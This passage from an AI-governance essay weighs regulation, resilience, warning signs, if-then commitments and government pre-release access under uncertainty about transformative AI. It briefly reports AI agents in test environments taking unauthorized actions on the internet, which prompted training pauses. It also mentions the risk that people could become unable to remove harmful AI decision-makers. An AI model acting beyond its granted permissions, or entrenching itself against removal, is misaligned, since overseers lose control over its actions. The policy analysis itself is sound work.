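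Casper and colleagues' answer depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban. But it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label provides the missing information.

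They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since added several for developers it covers.

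They also complained that five of the earlier article's seventeen signatories had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. Several signatories have since listed such ties in print. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't show that the argument was wrong.

Both sides want transparency, testing and incident reports, and differ mostly over how much to study the details first. Bommasani and colleagues thought researchers should study further which models a transparency law should cover, since nobody had solid evidence for the thresholds in existing policies. Casper and colleagues reply that a badly drawn threshold would only give some companies unnecessary paperwork. This seems right for registration, which is cheap, but less so for all 15 measures together, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

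Lazar, citing Casper and colleagues, says that beyond the horizon the best strategy is likely to be getting better evidence before deciding. Their version of this strategy begins with passing laws. A government that simply waited would be relying on companies to tell it what it needed to know.

Waiting works well when people know which observation would settle the question and have time to make it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements soon ruled out an impact, so nobody had to deflect the asteroid. The astronomers had seven years and knew what to measure, but people studying TAI can't be sure of either advantage.

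### Resilience and adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on how dangerous AI is, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means acting now to get better at dealing with surprises. They divide the measures into four groups: protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building up expertise and funding research; developing direct defenses, such as early warning systems; and making AI widely available, partly by encouraging developers to release models that anyone can download and modify.

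The first three groups of measures should help whichever view of AI is right, but the fourth could help or do harm depending on which one is. If AI is normal technology, spreading it widely prevents a few companies from gaining too much power and gives more people the means to defend themselves, but if superintelligence is coming, spreading AI widely could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously, and they reject the opposite policy of restricting powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that if everyone depended on the same few models, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere.

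Compromise doesn't help much, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because a measure that protects against one danger can make the other worse. Uncertainty does give some reason to postpone releasing the most capable models, since a developer can publish a model later but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. They could fairly reply that a monopoly is hard to undo too.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the fact that restrictions on AI weaken as it gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore ask what society can do, taking as given which systems exist and who has them. They divide the way AI causes harm into three steps, and people can intervene before each one. Someone uses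 a system dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects.

A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government. The manufacturer could make it harder to find out who works there, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It could train employees to recognize fake emails and let very few of them open the designs, which is defense. It could also keep some false designs on its servers so that the buyer couldn't trust what the thief had stolen, which is a remedy because it limits the damage after a theft.

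The three kinds of intervention need different amounts of foresight, although Bernardi and colleagues don't rank them this way. To prevent dangerous use, people have to guess who might do what. To defend against it, they have to know roughly how the attack would work. For a remedy, they may only need to know what could break. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whether a storm, an AI-designed attack or something nobody had imagined cut the power. The harder TAI is to foresee, the more of the budget should go to remedies like this.

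But some harms have no remedy. Bernardi and colleagues consider a society that has gradually handed its important decisions to AI. Among other remedies, they suggest removing harmful AI decision-makers from power, but by then people might be unable to do so. They also note that a disruption could become permanent if nobody dealt with it in time, and that societies often adapt slowly. Governments, for example, took decades to act against smoking after scientists understood its harms.

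### Warning signs

A ministry that can't predict when transformative AI will arrive can still decide in advance which events should make it act. Sarma and colleagues suggest using different signs for different policies. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do, even before a developer releases it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is already dangerous inside the developer's laboratory. Policies for displaced workers can respond to changes in wages and employment. Support for research and training shouldn't depend on timelines, since starting and stopping it wastes money.

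They give two examples of signs that would undermine the case for long timelines: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Both are fairly concrete, but the second would be hard to observe from outside a company.

In the worked example, better warning signs reduce *q*, the chance of a late warning. If *q* fell from 60 to 30 percent, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 19.5 to 10.5. A ministry that planned to wait should therefore be willing to pay up to 9 for that improvement, nearly twice the cost of the preparations. With the lower *q*, and if *u* were 0.45, waiting would cost about the same as preparing now and revising later.

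A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose a new system of unemployment payments takes three years to set up, and the first job losses come one year before the payments are needed. The government then has to do two years of the work before it sees any losses. It could pass the law and build the payment system first, and decide the size of the payments later. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government can wait to see displacement before it spends heavily on displaced workers, but has to build the means of paying them beforehand.

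### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment pairs a warning sign with a response decided in advance. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The promise applied whether the models reached that level in 2025 or 2040, so nobody had to agree on a forecast.

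On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports, outside reviews and a safety roadmap, and an appendix lists commitments related to competitors. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

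Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from AI companies worthless. Calling them worthless goes a little too far, because they helped legislators even where they didn't bind the companies. GovAI notes that these company policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

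The retreat does show that an if-then commitment solves only part of the problem. The company doesn't have to predict a date, but it still has to keep its promise when that becomes expensive. If one developer pauses and its rivals don't, it loses customers and the dangerous system may arrive almost as soon. A promise to pause only if rivals also pause would be easier to keep. But the company would need a way to check on them, and the Centre for Future Generations points out that satellites can find a large data center but can't show what is running inside it. A law can bind every developer in a country, but the same problem remains between countries.

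Later in 2026, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily halted reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorized actions on the internet. OpenAI had already done the same. On November 30, Anthropic announced a broader pause, covering the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so a company can pause without losing its investors' support.

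So a company can pause without having promised to. But outsiders can't plan around case-by-case decisions. A pause in releases also doesn't by itself stop a company from using its new models for AI research, and if the research feedback loop is the main danger, that internal use matters more than releases to customers.

Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

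1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. outside evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's
4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier, which means controlling how fast the most advanced AI develops

Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators would be useful whether or not anyone can foresee TAI. A speed limit would need much better measurements than anyone has. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a regulator relying on it couldn't tell whether the company had broken a limit of twice that pace.

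### Early access for governments

Governments can also ask to see new models before the public does. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Such a system does not require a forecast of TAI, because each new model starts the process.

Thirty days is long enough to test a model for dangerous skills and perhaps to repair some of the software it could attack, but far too short to pass a law or retrain workers. The period is also tied to the planned release, so the government could learn about a model long after its developer had begun using it for research.

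The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

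The secrecy removes much of the benefit. If officials find that a model can break into hospital computers, the hospitals need to know too. Companies can't prepare to meet an unpublished standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Casper and colleagues suggest giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version, which would keep the most sensitive details from attackers.

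### What cannot be left until later

Advanced AI may become very good at solving the problems it causes, which gives people a reason to put off much of this work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to later AI systems, but argue that others can't wait. Some will arrive before any AI is both capable enough to solve them and trustworthy enough to rely on. For others, the chance to act will have passed by the time such an AI exists.

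The chance to make agreements about sharing power, for example, can pass. Countries might agree today to share the benefits of TAI, because none of them can be sure of winning the race to build it. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Better advice from a superintelligence wouldn't restore the uncertainty that made the agreement possible.

This way of choosing priorities depends more on lead times and on what people can reverse than on how clearly anyone can foresee TAI. An AI may one day design a better tax system than any finance ministry could, so detailed plans for taxing AI profits can probably wait. But courts meant to restrain a government's use of AI need their powers before the government has the AI. A later AI could draft an excellent law to limit surveillance, but the officials who controlled the surveillance would have to agree to pass it.
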